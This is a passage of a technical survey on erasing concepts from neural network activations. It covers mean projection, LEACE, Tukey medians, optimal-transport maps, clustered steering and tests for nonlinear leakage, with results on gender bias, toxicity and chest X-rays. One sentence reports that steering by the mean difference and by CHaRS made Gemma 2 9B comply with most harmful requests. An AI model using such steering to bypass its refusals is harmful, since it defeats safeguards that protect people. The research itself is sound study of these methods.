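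LEACE deletes δ̂ whatever covariance matrix it uses, so a bad estimate of Σ doesn't make it leak more than mean projection does, but it does make the edit larger. LEACE replaces the component along δ̂ with a regression prediction from the perpendicular part, so the squared size of the edit is the squared error of that prediction. *High-Dimensional Asymptotics of Prediction* gives this error on new data as 1/(1 − d/n) times that of the true regression, which is a factor of ten with 900 dimensions and 1,000 examples.

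This leads to a simple rule for normally distributed classes. Let R² be the share of the within-class variance along δ̂ that the true regression explains. Among new activations of the same class, LEACE's edit varies less than mean projection's only if

d/n < R².

With 768 dimensions and 1,000 examples, the perpendicular part would have to explain more than 77% of the variance before LEACE was worth using. Checking the edit on the fitted data won't reveal the problem. With fewer examples than dimensions, the regression can normally fit every label exactly, so LEACE moves each fitted activation just as Oracle LEACE would, and the edit looks as small as possible.

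This is a reason to prefer the mean difference when labelled examples are scarce, but *shrinkage* is an intermediate option. It replaces Σ̂ with Σ̂ + λI, which raises the small eigenvalues before the inversion. *Supervised Classification Using Sparse Fisher's LDA* (2013) points out that Bickel and Levina's argument depends on the pseudoinverse of a low-rank matrix, so it doesn't cover estimates like Σ̂ + λI. In *High-Dimensional Asymptotics of Prediction*, simulations with 500 dimensions and 500 examples gave poor results without shrinkage. When neighbouring coordinates were strongly correlated, a small positive λ did well, and better than ignoring the correlations.

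With the shrunk covariance in LEACE's formula, λ = 0 gives LEACE and a very large λ gives mean projection. Every value in between also maps δ̂ to zero, so shrinkage does not weaken linear guardedness on the fitted data, and one can choose λ by measuring the edit size on held-out activations.

### Outliers and the Tukey median

A class mean is sensitive to extreme values. In a class of 500, one activation 5,000 units from the rest moves the mean by 10, which equals the concept gap in the example above. Haghighatkhah and colleagues therefore propose *Tukey median projection*, which replaces each class mean with a kind of multidimensional median.

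The *Tukey depth* of a point is the smallest number of data points on one side of any flat boundary through it, counting points on the boundary. A point at the edge of a cloud has low depth because some boundary through it has almost all the data on one side. A Tukey median is a point of greatest depth. The method projects out the difference between the two classes' Tukey medians.

After the projection, the two medians coincide. Any flat boundary through that shared point has, on each side, at least as many points from each class as the depth of that class's median, so it misclassifies at least that many points from each class. Moving the boundary sideways can correct errors in one class but only adds errors in the other. Every linear classifier therefore makes at least as many mistakes as the smaller of the two depths.

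This guarantee holds for any data, however extreme the outliers, but it is weak in high dimensions. If the smaller class has m points in d dimensions, the depth is guaranteed only to be at least m/(d + 1), rounded up. For the GloVe word vectors, with 7,500 words per class and 300 dimensions, this guarantees at least 25 mistakes among 15,000 words, so a classifier could still be 99.8% accurate. With 500 activations per class and 4,096 dimensions, it guarantees only one mistake. No other single projection can guarantee much more, since Haghighatkhah and colleagues construct data on which some classifier makes at most m/d mistakes, rounded up, after any single projection.

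Computing an exact Tukey median takes a great deal of computation in hundreds of dimensions, and fast approximations may return points with much lower depth. Haghighatkhah and colleagues tested only mean projection and recommend it in practice.

Equal medians don't imply equal means, so Tukey median projection doesn't guarantee linear guardedness. Whether to keep an outlier in the sample depends on where it came from. If it is a recording error, including it tilts δ̂ away from the true mean difference. If the model does produce such activations, the true class mean includes them, and leaving them out breaks the guarantee.

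### Labels that miss the model's concept

Random labelling errors are fairly harmless. If each label in a balanced sample has a 20% chance of being wrong, regardless of the activation, the two class means move towards each other along δ, so their difference shrinks to 60% of its length but keeps its direction. The errors do increase sampling error. In the example with 4,096 dimensions, the angle grows from 22 to 34 degrees, and the remaining gap in the true concept grows from 3.75 to 5.6.

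Systematic errors are worse because they change the direction itself. For instance, truth labels may follow common misconceptions, while the model represents something slightly different. EleutherAI's blog post on the mean difference covers this case. The labels mark a concept Z, but the model uses a related concept Z′, which it reads with an unknown linear predictor β·x + α. The only assumption is that this predictor is *admissible*, meaning that it also predicts Z better than a constant guess.

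Every admissible β has a positive inner product with δ. The post also proves the converse, that any β with a positive inner product with δ becomes admissible with a suitable scale and offset. The final theorem concerns steering, where adding a small multiple of a unit vector u to an activation changes the model's score in proportion to β·u. Since β is unknown, the post judges each u by its worst case over all admissible predictors, and concludes that δ/|δ| is best.

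The proof splits β into a part along δ and a part perpendicular to it. The perpendicular part can point anywhere, so if u has any component perpendicular to δ, some admissible β will oppose that component, and the edit will lower a score it should raise. Only u = δ/|δ| avoids this for every admissible β.

The last step establishes the sign of the effect but not its size. If we move any admissible predictor's weights and offset part of the way towards the best constant guess, the result still beats that guess because the loss is convex, so it is also admissible. Repeating this makes β·u as small as we like, so the worst case at δ is zero. Requiring β to have length 1 doesn't help, since β can be almost perpendicular to δ. The post's stated aim is a lower bound on the worst-case change, but the best such bound is zero.

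The proof's further claim that the effect in a wrong direction can be made arbitrarily negative is too strong, because very large weights in an irrelevant direction usually make a predictor worse than the constant guess. The conclusion still holds, since any negative value is worse than zero.

Sampling error weakens even the guarantee about the sign. For predictors with weights of length 1, the worst case for a direction at angle θ to δ is −sin θ. At the 22 degrees found above, the worst case is about −0.37, so the outputs of some admissible predictors would move the wrong way.

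The theorem is less reassuring for erasure than for steering. Deleting the labelled δ removes all of the mean difference for Z′ only if the two directions are parallel. If they are 30 degrees apart and the gap for Z′ is 10 standard deviations, a gap of 5 standard deviations remains after the edit, and a linear probe for Z′ is still more than 99% accurate.

### Leakage among people with the same diagnosis

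Accurate labels can also give a direction that mixes the concept with something correlated with it. In He and colleagues' chest X-rays, most patients with a chest tube also had a collapsed lung. The mean difference between images with and without a tube is therefore partly a difference between collapsed and healthy lungs. Erasing this direction removes some information about collapsed lungs, which the model is allowed to use, and leaves some information about the tube.

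The study used 19,237 radiographs from a hospital in New Zealand, and a tube was visible in 1,423 of them. He and colleagues kept each patient's images on one side of every split and tested on patients whose images had not been used to fit the eraser or the attacker. They used 80% of the remaining patients to fit the eraser and 20% to fit the attacker. They fixed the analysis plan before the main experiment, although earlier exploratory runs had used the same images.

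The table compares LEACE with the variant that works within each diagnosis, using AUROCs for activations from RAD-DINO, a model trained on chest X-rays. In the first two rows, the attacker is either a logistic regression or a small neural network, whichever did better on validation data.

| What is predicted | Unedited | LEACE | LEACE within each diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tube, from the activation alone | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
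| Tube, among patients with the same diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
| The same, logistic regression only | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |
| Collapsed lung, linear probe | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Collapsed lung, neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |

Someone who knew only the diagnosis could predict whether a patient had the tube with an AUROC of 0.886. After LEACE, an attacker with only the activation reached 0.804, which is lower, so comparing the two figures would not expose a problem. But among patients with the same diagnosis, the attacker still reached 0.771 (95% interval 0.744 to 0.797), so the activations contained information about treatment history that the diagnosis did not.

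Part of the linear leakage is sampling error. Logistic regression reached 0.608 among patients without a collapsed lung and 0.604 among those with one, compared with 0.564 and 0.530 when LEACE was fitted on the activations under attack. The leakage that remains in the second case comes from the association between tube and diagnosis, so fitting LEACE on more data would not remove it.

Some leakage can remain even without an association. LEACE removes the linear signal within a group only if the mean difference in that group is parallel to the overall one. If the tube shifts the activations in non-parallel directions in collapsed and healthy lungs, removing a single direction can't erase both shifts.

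Erasing within each diagnosis avoided about three quarters of LEACE's damage to the linear diagnosis probe, with about the same leakage to the stronger attacker. But it gives up the guarantee for the whole population and requires estimating a direction for each diagnosis. Among images without a collapsed lung, only about 100 with a tube were available for fitting in 768 dimensions. Logistic regression detected the tube better in this group after the within-diagnosis edit than after ordinary LEACE (0.651 against 0.608). By the formula for the remaining gap, so few examples could leave an ideal linear probe with an AUROC of up to about 0.98, but the real attacker had only about two dozen such images to learn from.

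On the face photographs, where most pairs of attributes are only weakly associated, the benefit was smaller. Among the third of pairs with the strongest association, erasing within groups removed about two thirds of the task loss caused by comparing faces with and without the concept. Among the third with the weakest association, it did slightly worse than LEACE. The average improvement over all 85 pairs was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

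He and colleagues also tested an edit that uses each patient's true label to subtract the overall mean difference, as Oracle LEACE does. The edit increased leakage compared with no edit. Among patients with the same diagnosis, a neural network attacker's AUROC rose from 0.877 to 0.944 with RAD-DINO and from 0.803 to 0.946 with another biomedical model.

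## Matching whole distributions with optimal transport

Two classes with equal means can still differ in spread or shape, and a nonlinear predictor can use that difference. To stop every predictor, an edit has to give both classes the same distribution. Optimal transport is the mathematics of turning one distribution into another with the least movement. When two classes differ only by a shift, this movement is a translation by the mean difference, and mean projection erases the concept completely.

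From here on, the label Z is 1 for inputs with the concept and 0 for the rest. The classes have means μ₁ and μ₀ and covariances Σ₁ and Σ₀.

### Moving one distribution onto another

Suppose a source class has activations at 0 and 1 and a target class has them at 3 and 6, with equal probability. There are two ways to move the source points onto the target points. Sending 0 to 3 and 1 to 6 gives a mean squared movement of (9 + 25)/2 = 17. Sending 0 to 6 and 1 to 3 gives (36 + 4)/2 = 20, so the first way is better.

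A *transport plan* lists how much probability goes from each source point to each target point. The squared *Wasserstein distance*, W², is the lowest mean squared distance moved under any plan. If the best plan sends each source point to a single target point, it is an *optimal-transport map*.

With squared distances, the movement splits into two parts. If a plan pairs a source activation X with a target activation Y, then

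E|X − Y|² = |E[X] − E[Y]|² + E|(X − E[X]) − (Y − E[Y])|².

The cross term is zero because the centred activations average to zero. The first term on the right is the same for every plan, so only the second depends on how we pair the points. W² is therefore the squared gap between the means plus the squared distance between the centred distributions. In the example, the means are 0.5 and 4.5, so the squared gap is 16. The centred points are ±0.5 and ±1.5, so the squared distance between the centred distributions is 1.

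When the cost is the squared distance, the best translation is always the mean difference. *Relative Translation Invariant Wasserstein Distance* (2024) points out that this need not hold for other powers of the distance.

If the target points were at 4 and 5, the centred distributions would coincide and the second term would be zero. The optimal map would add 4 to each point. *On Wasserstein distances for affine transformations of random vectors* (2023) proves that the distance between any distribution with finite variance and a translated copy of it is the length of the translation.

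### The map between two Gaussians

For two normal distributions, the optimal map has a closed form. The map from the class with the concept to the class without it is

T(x) = μ₀ + A(x − μ₁), with A = Σ₁^(−1/2) (Σ₁^(1/2) Σ₀ Σ₁^(1/2))^(1/2) Σ₁^(−1/2).

The transport map moves the mean of the first class to the mean of the second, and the matrix A stretches or squeezes the first class's points so that their covariance becomes Σ₀. In one dimension, A is the ratio of the standard deviations.

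Many matrices can turn a cloud with covariance Σ₁ into one with covariance Σ₀, and A is the one that moves the points least. Suppose two clouds have equal means, one wide with Σ₁ = [[4, 0], [0, 1]] and the other tall with Σ₀ = [[1, 0], [0, 4]]. Rotating the wide cloud by 90 degrees produces the tall one, with a mean squared movement of 10. The formula gives A = [[0.5, 0], [0, 2]], which halves the first coordinate and doubles the second, with a mean squared movement of 2.

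To see why A is best, let B be any matrix with BΣ₁Bᵀ = Σ₀. Once the means coincide, the mean squared movement under B is tr Σ₁ + tr Σ₀ − 2 tr M, where tr is the sum of the diagonal entries and M = Σ₁^(1/2)BΣ₁^(1/2). The movement is therefore smallest when tr M is largest. The requirement on B implies that MMᵀ = Σ₁^(1/2)Σ₀Σ₁^(1/2), and of all matrices M that satisfy this, the symmetric square root of the right-hand side has the largest trace. Setting M to that root and solving for B gives A.

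The squared distance is a mean term plus a covariance term:

W² = δ·δ + [tr Σ₁ + tr Σ₀ − 2 tr (Σ₁^(1/2) Σ₀ Σ₁^(1/2))^(1/2)].

The part in square brackets is the squared *Bures distance* between the covariances. If the two clouds share principal axes, it equals the sum of the squared differences between their standard deviations along those axes.

When the covariances are equal, A is the identity matrix, the Bures distance is zero and the map is x − δ. *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering* (Abdullaev, Wong and colleagues, 2026) uses this to explain that steering by the mean difference, which adds the same vector to every activation, is optimal transport only if the two classes have the same shape.

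For other distributions, the Gaussian formula, applied to their means and covariances, gives a lower bound on the distance between them, according to a result cited in *Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features* (Quirke and Belrose, 2025). The bound equals the true distance only if the map T, computed from the same means and covariances, carries one distribution onto the other. For example, a variable that is −1 or +1 with equal probability has the same mean and variance as a standard normal variable, so the formula gives a distance of zero, but the true squared distance is about 0.40.

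### Shifted classes: complete erasure by projection

Suppose that the two classes are *shifted classes*, which means that the activations with the concept have the same distribution as those without it, moved by δ. Then we can write every activation as

X = W + Zδ,

where W has the same distribution in both classes and is therefore independent of Z. Let P be the matrix of any edit with Pδ = 0. The edited activation is

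PX = PW + ZPδ = PW,

apart from a constant. It depends only on W, so it is independent of Z. No predictor can do better than a constant guess, even a deep network with unlimited data.

This covers both mean projection and LEACE. It also explains the four-point example, where the upper pair of points is a copy of the lower pair. The distribution of W can have clusters, outliers or a long tail on one side, as long as both classes have them in the same places relative to their centres.

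Mean projection erases a concept completely when one class is a shifted copy of the other, but this condition isn't necessary. The projection keeps the part of the activation perpendicular to δ and sets the rest to a constant, so erasure is complete if and only if the perpendicular part has the same distribution in both classes. The classes can differ in any way along δ.

### The exact condition for Gaussian classes

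For normally distributed classes, we can turn this into a test on the covariances. After mean projection, the class means are equal and the class covariances are PΣ₁P and PΣ₀P. A normal distribution is fully determined by its mean and covariance, so the concept is gone exactly when P(Σ₁ − Σ₀)P = 0. This is equivalent to

Σ₁ − Σ₀ = δaᵀ + aδᵀ for some vector a.

If the difference has this form, each term contains a δ that P sends to zero. For the converse, write D = Σ₁ − Σ₀, let u be δ scaled to length 1, and substitute P = I − uuᵀ into PDP = 0. Rearranging gives

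D = u(Du)ᵀ + (Du)uᵀ − (uᵀDu)uuᵀ,

which has the required form with a = (Du − ½(uᵀDu)u)/|δ|.

If we rotate the axes so that δ lies along the first one, the condition is that the two covariance matrices agree everywhere outside the first row and first column. In the table, Σ₀ is the identity matrix and δ points along the first axis.

| Σ₁ | What differs between the classes | After mean projection |
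|---|---|---|
| [[4, 0], [0, 1]] | Variance along δ | Concept gone |
| [[2, 0.5], [0.5, 1]] | Variance along δ and its covariance with the other coordinate | Concept gone |
| [[1, 0], [0, 4]] | Variance of the other coordinate | Large values of the other coordinate suggest Z = 1 |

Real activations are unlikely to meet this condition exactly. With 4,096 dimensions, the difference between two covariance matrices has about 8.4 million free entries, and the vector a can account for only 4,096 of them. In practice, the mismatch matters to the extent that a nonlinear predictor can use it to recover the concept. If the classes aren't normally distributed, the condition is still necessary but not sufficient, because the perpendicular parts could have equal covariances but different shapes.

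Another projection may not erase the concept. Suppose one class has a larger variance than the other in every direction. A linear edit that keeps even one direction then leaves a readable difference, so a linear edit must delete everything to erase the concept completely.

Less drastic edits can match the distributions only partly. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* chooses its projection using the maximum mean discrepancy, a measure of the difference between two distributions that is zero only when they are identical. Quirke and Belrose apply LEACE and then delete the directions in which the class covariances differ most, one at a time. In their image experiments, networks usually learned the classes more easily after both edits than after LEACE alone. They suspected that deleting the directions with the highest variance had partly normalised the data, which can help training, but a test of this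 explanation was inconclusive.

### Matching means and covariances

An edit can do more if it can treat the classes differently. Singh and colleagues derive two versions of steering that change only the unwanted class. The first equalises only the means, by adding the mean difference to that class. The second also equalises the covariances, by applying the Gaussian map T.

This map equalises the means and covariances of any two distributions with invertible covariances, whether or not they are normal. If they are normal, it makes the classes identical. The constraints determine A only when combined with the requirement of least movement. The paper's appendix remarks that the constraints alone are enough, but the rotation of the wide cloud is a counterexample.

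A *quadratic predictor* can use squares and products of coordinates as well as the coordinates themselves. Quirke and Belrose prove that if the classes have equal means and covariances, no quadratic predictor can beat the constant guess under any convex loss. The earlier argument from Jensen's inequality still works because a quadratic predictor's average score in a class depends only on the class's mean and covariance. The same result holds for polynomials of any degree N if the average of every product of up to N coordinates is the same in each class. A predictor outside the family can still succeed. In the example of the ±1 variable and the normal variable, checking whether the value is exactly ±1 identifies the class every time.

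Singh and colleagues also asked whether texts about people of the same gender stay close together after the edit, a problem that critics of word-vector debiasing had raised. They prove that matching means and covariances makes the average squared distance between two activations the same whether they come from the same class or different classes, though equal means and equal total variance would be enough. An average over all pairs is a poor guide to near neighbours, so they also measured those directly. After covariance matching, about 52% of the 128 nearest neighbours of a biography shared its gender, which is close to chance.

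### Results on gender, dialect and toxicity

The main fairness experiment used the web biographies with 28 professions. Singh and colleagues moved the activations of men's biographies towards those of women's biographies, then trained a logistic regression to predict the profession. The edit used gender labels predicted by a small neural network instead of the true labels. The network was right 96.8% of the time on held-out data. The "gap" in the table is the same root mean square gap between men and women that Belrose and colleagues measured.

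| Edit | BERT gap | BERT accuracy | GPT-2 gap | GPT-2 accuracy | Llama 2 gap | Llama 2 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.155 | 79.9% | 0.168 | 67.6% | 0.143 | 78.6% |
| LEACE | 0.137 | 79.7% | 0.093 | 67.0% | 0.133 | 79.5% |
| Mean matching | 0.141 | 79.7% | 0.094 | 67.0% | 0.139 | 79.7% |
| Mean and covariance matching | 0.093 | 78.5% | 0.070 | 66.0% | 0.085 | 78.3% |

LEACE and mean matching gave almost the same results, as expected from two edits that equalise the same means. On BERT and Llama 2 they hardly reduced the gap, while covariance matching reduced it by about 40%. Covariance matching lowered accuracy by 0.3 to 1.6 points compared with no edit.

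Covariances matter even though the profession classifier is linear, because the gap compares men and women within a profession, and equal overall means don't guarantee equal means within each profession. The covariance of a gender's activations includes the spread between the averages of its professions. Matching the covariances therefore also makes the arrangement of these averages more similar for men and women, which probably explains part of the improvement.

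Covariance matching had no advantage over mean matching on a second dataset, which contained tweets in African American English and Standard American English. The task was to predict whether a tweet's sentiment was positive. Singh and colleagues varied the link between dialect and sentiment in ten steps, from no link to 95% of the African American English tweets being positive. Averaged over the ten steps, the gap between dialects was 0.116 without an edit, 0.042 with covariance matching and 0.034 with mean matching. At 95%, the strongest link, either edit lowered accuracy from 90.7% to 64.7%, presumably because the classifier had been relying on dialect to predict sentiment.

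In the toxicity experiment, they edited the last hidden state of GPT-2 (large) at every step of text generation. They fitted the maps on comments that people had rated as toxic or not, and normally applied them only to states closer to the toxic mean than to the non-toxic mean. The model wrote 25 continuations for each of 10,000 harmless prompts. The *expected maximum toxicity* is the score of the most toxic continuation, averaged over prompts. *Perplexity* measures how badly a language model predicts a text, so lower is better. The table gives the perplexity of the generated text under a larger model and the edited model's perplexity on Wikipedia articles.

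| Edit | States edited | Expected maximum toxicity | Perplexity of generated text | Perplexity on Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.39 | 24.7 | 22.6 |
| Mean matching | Near the toxic mean | 0.33 | 28.0 | 22.7 |
| Mean and covariance matching | Near the toxic mean | 0.29 | 30.7 | 24.2 |
| Mean matching | All | 0.28 | 32.4 | 23.7 |
| Mean and covariance matching | All | 0.17 | 36.4 | 54.0 |

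Covariance matching reduced toxicity more than mean matching when both used the same states. But translating all the states worked about as well as covariance matching on the selected ones, with slightly less damage on Wikipedia. Applying the covariance map to all the states was far more harmful, because it also stretches harmless states along directions that were already right, while a translation only shifts them by a constant.

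Neither edit matched the best specialised methods, one of which reached a toxicity of 0.21 with better fluency. Unlike the affine edits, those methods need extra training or gradients during generation. Singh and colleagues suspect a mismatch between fitting and applying the maps, because they fitted them on the final token of each comment but applied them at every token.

The Gaussian map requires two covariance matrices, which are harder to estimate than δ. *From Suppression to Repair* (2026) uses the map to make vision-language models less likely to describe objects that aren't in the picture. It restricts the activations to a small subspace and then shrinks each covariance towards that of a round cloud with the same total variance. With full shrinkage, both clouds are round, so the map reduces to a translation and a single rescaling.

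### Concepts with several clusters

A concept may take several forms, each of which shifts activations differently. Toxic comments, for instance, include insults, threats and obscenity. Suppose that texts fall into two equally common topics, and that the concept is equally common in both but moves activations by (0, 2, 0) in the first and by (0, 0, 2) in the second. The overall mean difference is then (0, 1, 1). Projecting out this direction leaves shifts of (0, 1, −1) and (0, −1, 1), which cancel on average. A predictor that can identify the topic from the first coordinate can still predict the concept.

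Projecting out both shifts solves the problem. More generally, suppose the classes are shifted copies of each other within every cluster, and each cluster is equally common in both classes. Then projecting out the span of all the shifts erases the concept completely, because the argument for shifted classes applies within each cluster and knowing the cluster doesn't help predict the label. If some clusters are more common in one class than in the other, a predictor can use cluster membership to help predict the label.

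Abdullaev and colleagues use clusters for steering in a method called CHaRS. It works in four steps:

1. Divide the activations of each class into clusters with k-means, which assigns each activation to the nearest of several centres.
2. Find a transport plan between the two sets of centres, with a penalty that makes the plan spread each cluster's probability over several targets.
3. Give each source cluster a displacement from its own centre to the average of its targets.
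4. Move each new activation by a weighted average of the displacements, with more weight on nearby clusters.

The method assumes that matched clusters differ only in their means, though they could also differ in covariance. Abdullaev and colleagues tried letting each cluster have its own variances and found no improvement, possibly because each cluster had too few examples.

In a test of toxic generation, CHaRS left 0.53%, 1.23% and 1.03% of continuations toxic on Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Linear-AcT, which shifts and rescales each coordinate separately, left 0.67%, 1.93% and 1.80%. Another test compared CHaRS with adding the mean difference to make models comply with harmful requests. On Gemma 2 9B, adding the mean difference succeeded on 91.35% of requests and CHaRS on 98.08%, a difference of seven requests out of 104.

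Makarov (2026), in *One Vector or Many?*, questions how much the clusters contribute. He proves that the average displacement, weighted by source cluster size, is exactly the mean difference under any transport plan. This is because the plan has to fill every target cluster exactly, so the average destination is the mean of the target class. A clustered map can therefore differ from ordinary steering only if the weights for a given activation differ from the cluster sizes.

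With CHaRS's default settings, the weights stay close to those sizes. Makarov compared CHaRS with adding the mean difference at every layer of Gemma-2-2B and Granite-3.1-2B. The two methods were statistically equivalent in all eight tests, within 10% for toxicity and 2% for perplexity. The clusters may therefore contribute little to CHaRS's advantage over Linear-AcT.

Makarov then built a version that depends more strongly on the activation, with 32 clusters fitted on individual tokens and most of the weight on the nearest ones. At a high steering strength, it left 37–39% less toxicity than the mean difference on Gemma and 51–61% less on Granite. But a nearly constant vector derived from the same clusters also left 14–30% less than the mean difference, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from treating tokens differently. The gain on Granite also appeared with two other toxicity classifiers,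 but the gain on Gemma appeared with only one of them.

### An eraser that knows every label

Steering moves one class onto the other. Erasure can change the inputs less by moving both classes to a distribution in between, called the *barycentre*. If a share p of the inputs has the concept, moving that class all the way gives a mean squared distance of pW² over all inputs. The smallest mean squared distance for erasure is p(1 − p)W², reached by moving that class a fraction 1 − p of the way and the other class a fraction p. With balanced classes, this is half the mean squared distance of steering.

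When the classes differ only by a shift, W² is δ·δ, and the edit that matches them with the least mean squared movement is Oracle LEACE, the translation by (p − Z)δ. *LEACE* derives this edit by regressing each coordinate of the activation on the label, the reverse of the usual direction. The regression predicts the class mean, so the edit subtracts the class mean from each activation and adds the overall mean. This works for any number of classes, so the formula extends to concepts with more than two values.

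If the classes really are shifted copies, Oracle LEACE turns X = W + Zδ into W + pδ, which contains no information about Z. If they have different shapes, the edit can make the label easier to read than before. Suppose that an activation is always 0 or 1, and that it is 1 in 60% of inputs with the concept and 40% of the others. With balanced classes, the best possible guess is right 60% of the time. The mean difference is 0.2, so Oracle LEACE subtracts 0.1 from activations with the concept and adds 0.1 to the rest:

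| Class | Original values | Edited values | Edited mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the concept | 0 and 1 | −0.1 and 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Without the concept | 0 and 1 | 0.1 and 1.1 | 0.5 |

The means are now equal, so the activations linearly guard the concept. But no value occurs in both classes, so a nonlinear predictor can identify the label every time. The edit used the label to choose the shift, and the shift can still be detected in the result. LEACE and mean projection would each map every activation in this example to a single constant.

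Quirke and Belrose measured this effect, which they call *backfiring*, by applying an eraser to images and training new networks to recognise the classes. The eraser uses labels to match covariances as well as means. It applies a different affine map to each class, moving them all to the barycentre of Gaussians with the classes' original means and covariances. Pixel values lie in a fixed range, so the original images fill the same box in every class. The maps turn this box into a different shape for each class, and a flexible network can learn to recognise the shapes.

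They scored difficulty by the area under the learning curve, so a lower number means the network learned the classes more easily. On normalised CIFAR-10 images, LEACE raised the score of a simple feedforward network from 7.14 to 8.49, and the covariance eraser raised it to 11.41. For ConvNeXt V2, a modern image network, LEACE raised the score only from 5.09 to 5.20, while the covariance eraser lowered it to 1.67. In modern architectures, the loss typically stayed high for about 16 passes through the data, then fell sharply to below that of networks trained on unedited images.

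EleutherAI therefore advises against training deep networks on activations edited with Oracle LEACE. It suspects the method is most useful inside a frozen model, whose later layers cannot learn the traces the edit leaves.

Another way to avoid adding information is to estimate the label from the activation. EleutherAI's *Free Form LEACE* derives the smallest edit of any kind, linear or not, that equalises the class means using the activation alone. Let f(x) be the probability that an input with activation x has the concept. For two classes, the edit is

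r(x) = x − [p(1 − p) / Var(f(X))] (f(x) − p) δ.

If f is linear in x, this edit is LEACE. If the activation determines the label, f(x) equals Z and the edit is the same as Oracle LEACE. Estimating f is difficult in thousands of dimensions, though EleutherAI suggests that a neural network might do it with enough data.

*MUtE* (Saillenfest, 2026) uses a predicted label to match whole distributions. Saillenfest argues that the ideal eraser applies a separate invertible map to each class, and that all the maps produce the same distribution. This loses only the concept, since anyone who knows the label can reverse the edit. To approximate such maps, MUtE repeatedly rotates the activations and reshapes each coordinate to a standard normal distribution, using different curves for each predicted class. The first round moves the median of each coordinate to zero in every class. In roughly symmetric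 data, this is mostly a translation along the mean difference, and later rounds correct the remaining differences in shape. When the classifier predicts the wrong class, the activation goes through the wrong map, so the final distributions match only approximately.

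## Testing for nonlinear leakage

Mean projection prevents any predictor from recovering the concept when the two classes' activation distributions are shifted copies of each other, but training doesn't guarantee this. Anyone who needs more than linear guardedness has to test how well a nonlinear predictor can still recover the concept after projection.

### How much a difference in spread gives away

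Suppose that mean projection has matched the class means perfectly, and that one of the remaining coordinates is normally distributed around 0 in both classes. Its standard deviation is 1 without the concept and 2 with it. Values far from 0 are then more likely to come from the wide class. The two densities cross where

exp(−x²/2) = ½ exp(−x²/8),

which gives x² = (8/3) ln 2 ≈ 1.85, or x ≈ ±1.36. A quadratic predictor that answers "concept" whenever x² is above 1.85 is right for 83% of the narrow class and 50% of the wide one. With balanced classes, its accuracy is 66%.

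With several independent coordinates of this kind, the best predictor sums their squares and compares the total with a threshold. The table gives its accuracy, and a second column gives the accuracy when the difference in spread is much smaller.

| Coordinates | Standard deviations 1 and 2 | Standard deviations 1 and 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66% | 52% |
| 10 | 93% | 58% |
| 50 | 99.97% | 68% |
| 1,000 | Almost 100% | 98% |

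A 10% difference in spread between the classes is nearly useless for predicting the concept from any one coordinate, but a classifier that combines a thousand independent coordinates can predict it reliably. Real coordinates are correlated, so a thousand of them may be only as informative as a far smaller number of independent ones. Still, neither mean projection nor LEACE reduces this leak, because both leave everything perpendicular to δ unchanged.

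### A test procedure

A reasonable test goes as follows:

1. Split the data into three parts: one to fit the eraser, one to train probes and one to score them. Keep texts about the same person in the same part.
2. Compute the accuracy of always guessing the larger class on the scoring data. With 2,400 scoring examples, a measured accuracy is uncertain by about 2 points either way. Narrowing this to half a point takes about 38,000.
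3. Train new probes on the edited activations in order of capacity: logistic regression, logistic regression with squares and products added, a support vector machine with a Gaussian kernel, and a multilayer network. For 768 coordinates there are about 295,000 squares and products, so the quadratic probe may have to work on a subset of principal components, and could miss a leak in the others.
4. Train the same probes on the unedited activations, and on activations from which the same number of random directions has been deleted.
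5. Plant a leak. Give the edited activations random labels, stretch one of the two groups by 10%, and see whether the probes notice. If they don't, they would miss a real leak of that size too.

Different failures have different remedies:

| Result | Likely cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| The linear probe beats the baseline | Error in the estimated δ, or scoring data unlike the fitting data | More, or more representative, examples |
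| Only the quadratic and stronger probes do | Different class covariances | Matching the covariances, or deleting the directions where they differ most |
| Only the kernel and multilayer probes do | Different shapes, or several clusters | One direction per cluster, or a nonlinear eraser |
| The kernel probe does, but the multilayer network doesn't | The network has trained badly | Other training settings, or fewer dimensions |
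| Deleting random directions lowers accuracy just as much | The edit has removed a large part of everything | A smaller edit |

A badly trained probe can make erasure appear successful when it isn't. In *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) trained an encoder with four hidden layers to remove a concept in a single step. Multilayer probes then scored at chance, while a support vector machine with a narrow Gaussian kernel reached about 80%. After the number of dimensions was reduced, the same multilayer probes did about as well as the support vector machine, which shows that the encoder had not removed the information.

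Akbari and colleagues therefore report the highest accuracy from ten runs, three with multilayer networks and seven with support vector machines. Choosing the best run on separate validation data is better, since the maximum of ten noisy scores is biased upwards. They also look at training accuracy. If a large network can't fit the labels of its own training examples, the classes probably overlap.

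### What the probes found

In the original experiments on GloVe word vectors, nonlinear classifiers recovered gender with 81.6% accuracy after mean projection and with more than 90% after R-LACE. This gap is weak evidence that mean projection leaks less, because mean projection is the exact solution to R-LACE's minimax game when there is one direction to delete. Differences in the classifiers and word lists are a more likely explanation.

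*Nonlinear Concept Erasure* uses the same probe on three datasets, a multilayer perceptron from the scikit-learn library trained for at most 20 iterations. FaRM and KRaM are nonlinear erasers that train a network to spread out the activations sharing a label. The table gives probe accuracy in percent, averaged over five runs.

| Data and concept | Chance | No edit | LEACE | FaRM | KRaM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
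| GloVe vectors, gender | 50.0 | 100.0 | 96.3 | 52.7 | 53.7 |
| Biographies (BERT), gender | 53.5 | 99.4 | 98.6 | 58.8 | 56.4 |
| Tweets (DeepMoji), dialect | 50.0 | 88.0 | 84.5 | 53.7 | 53.7 |

This probe performed almost as well after LEACE as before. Mean projection should do no better, since the two edits leave the same information behind. LEACE did make the concept somewhat harder to learn, as encoding the gender labels of the biographies using a probe took 2.7 kilobits before the edit and 15.7 kilobits after it.

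The last two columns may make FaRM and KRaM look more effective than they are. On BERT vectors of the same collection of biographies, KRaM came within 3 points of chance in this table. But when Akbari and colleagues attacked KRaM and other earlier methods with their ten runs, the best of them was still 8 points above chance. The two groups ran their own versions of the erasers, so the probes may not explain the whole difference.

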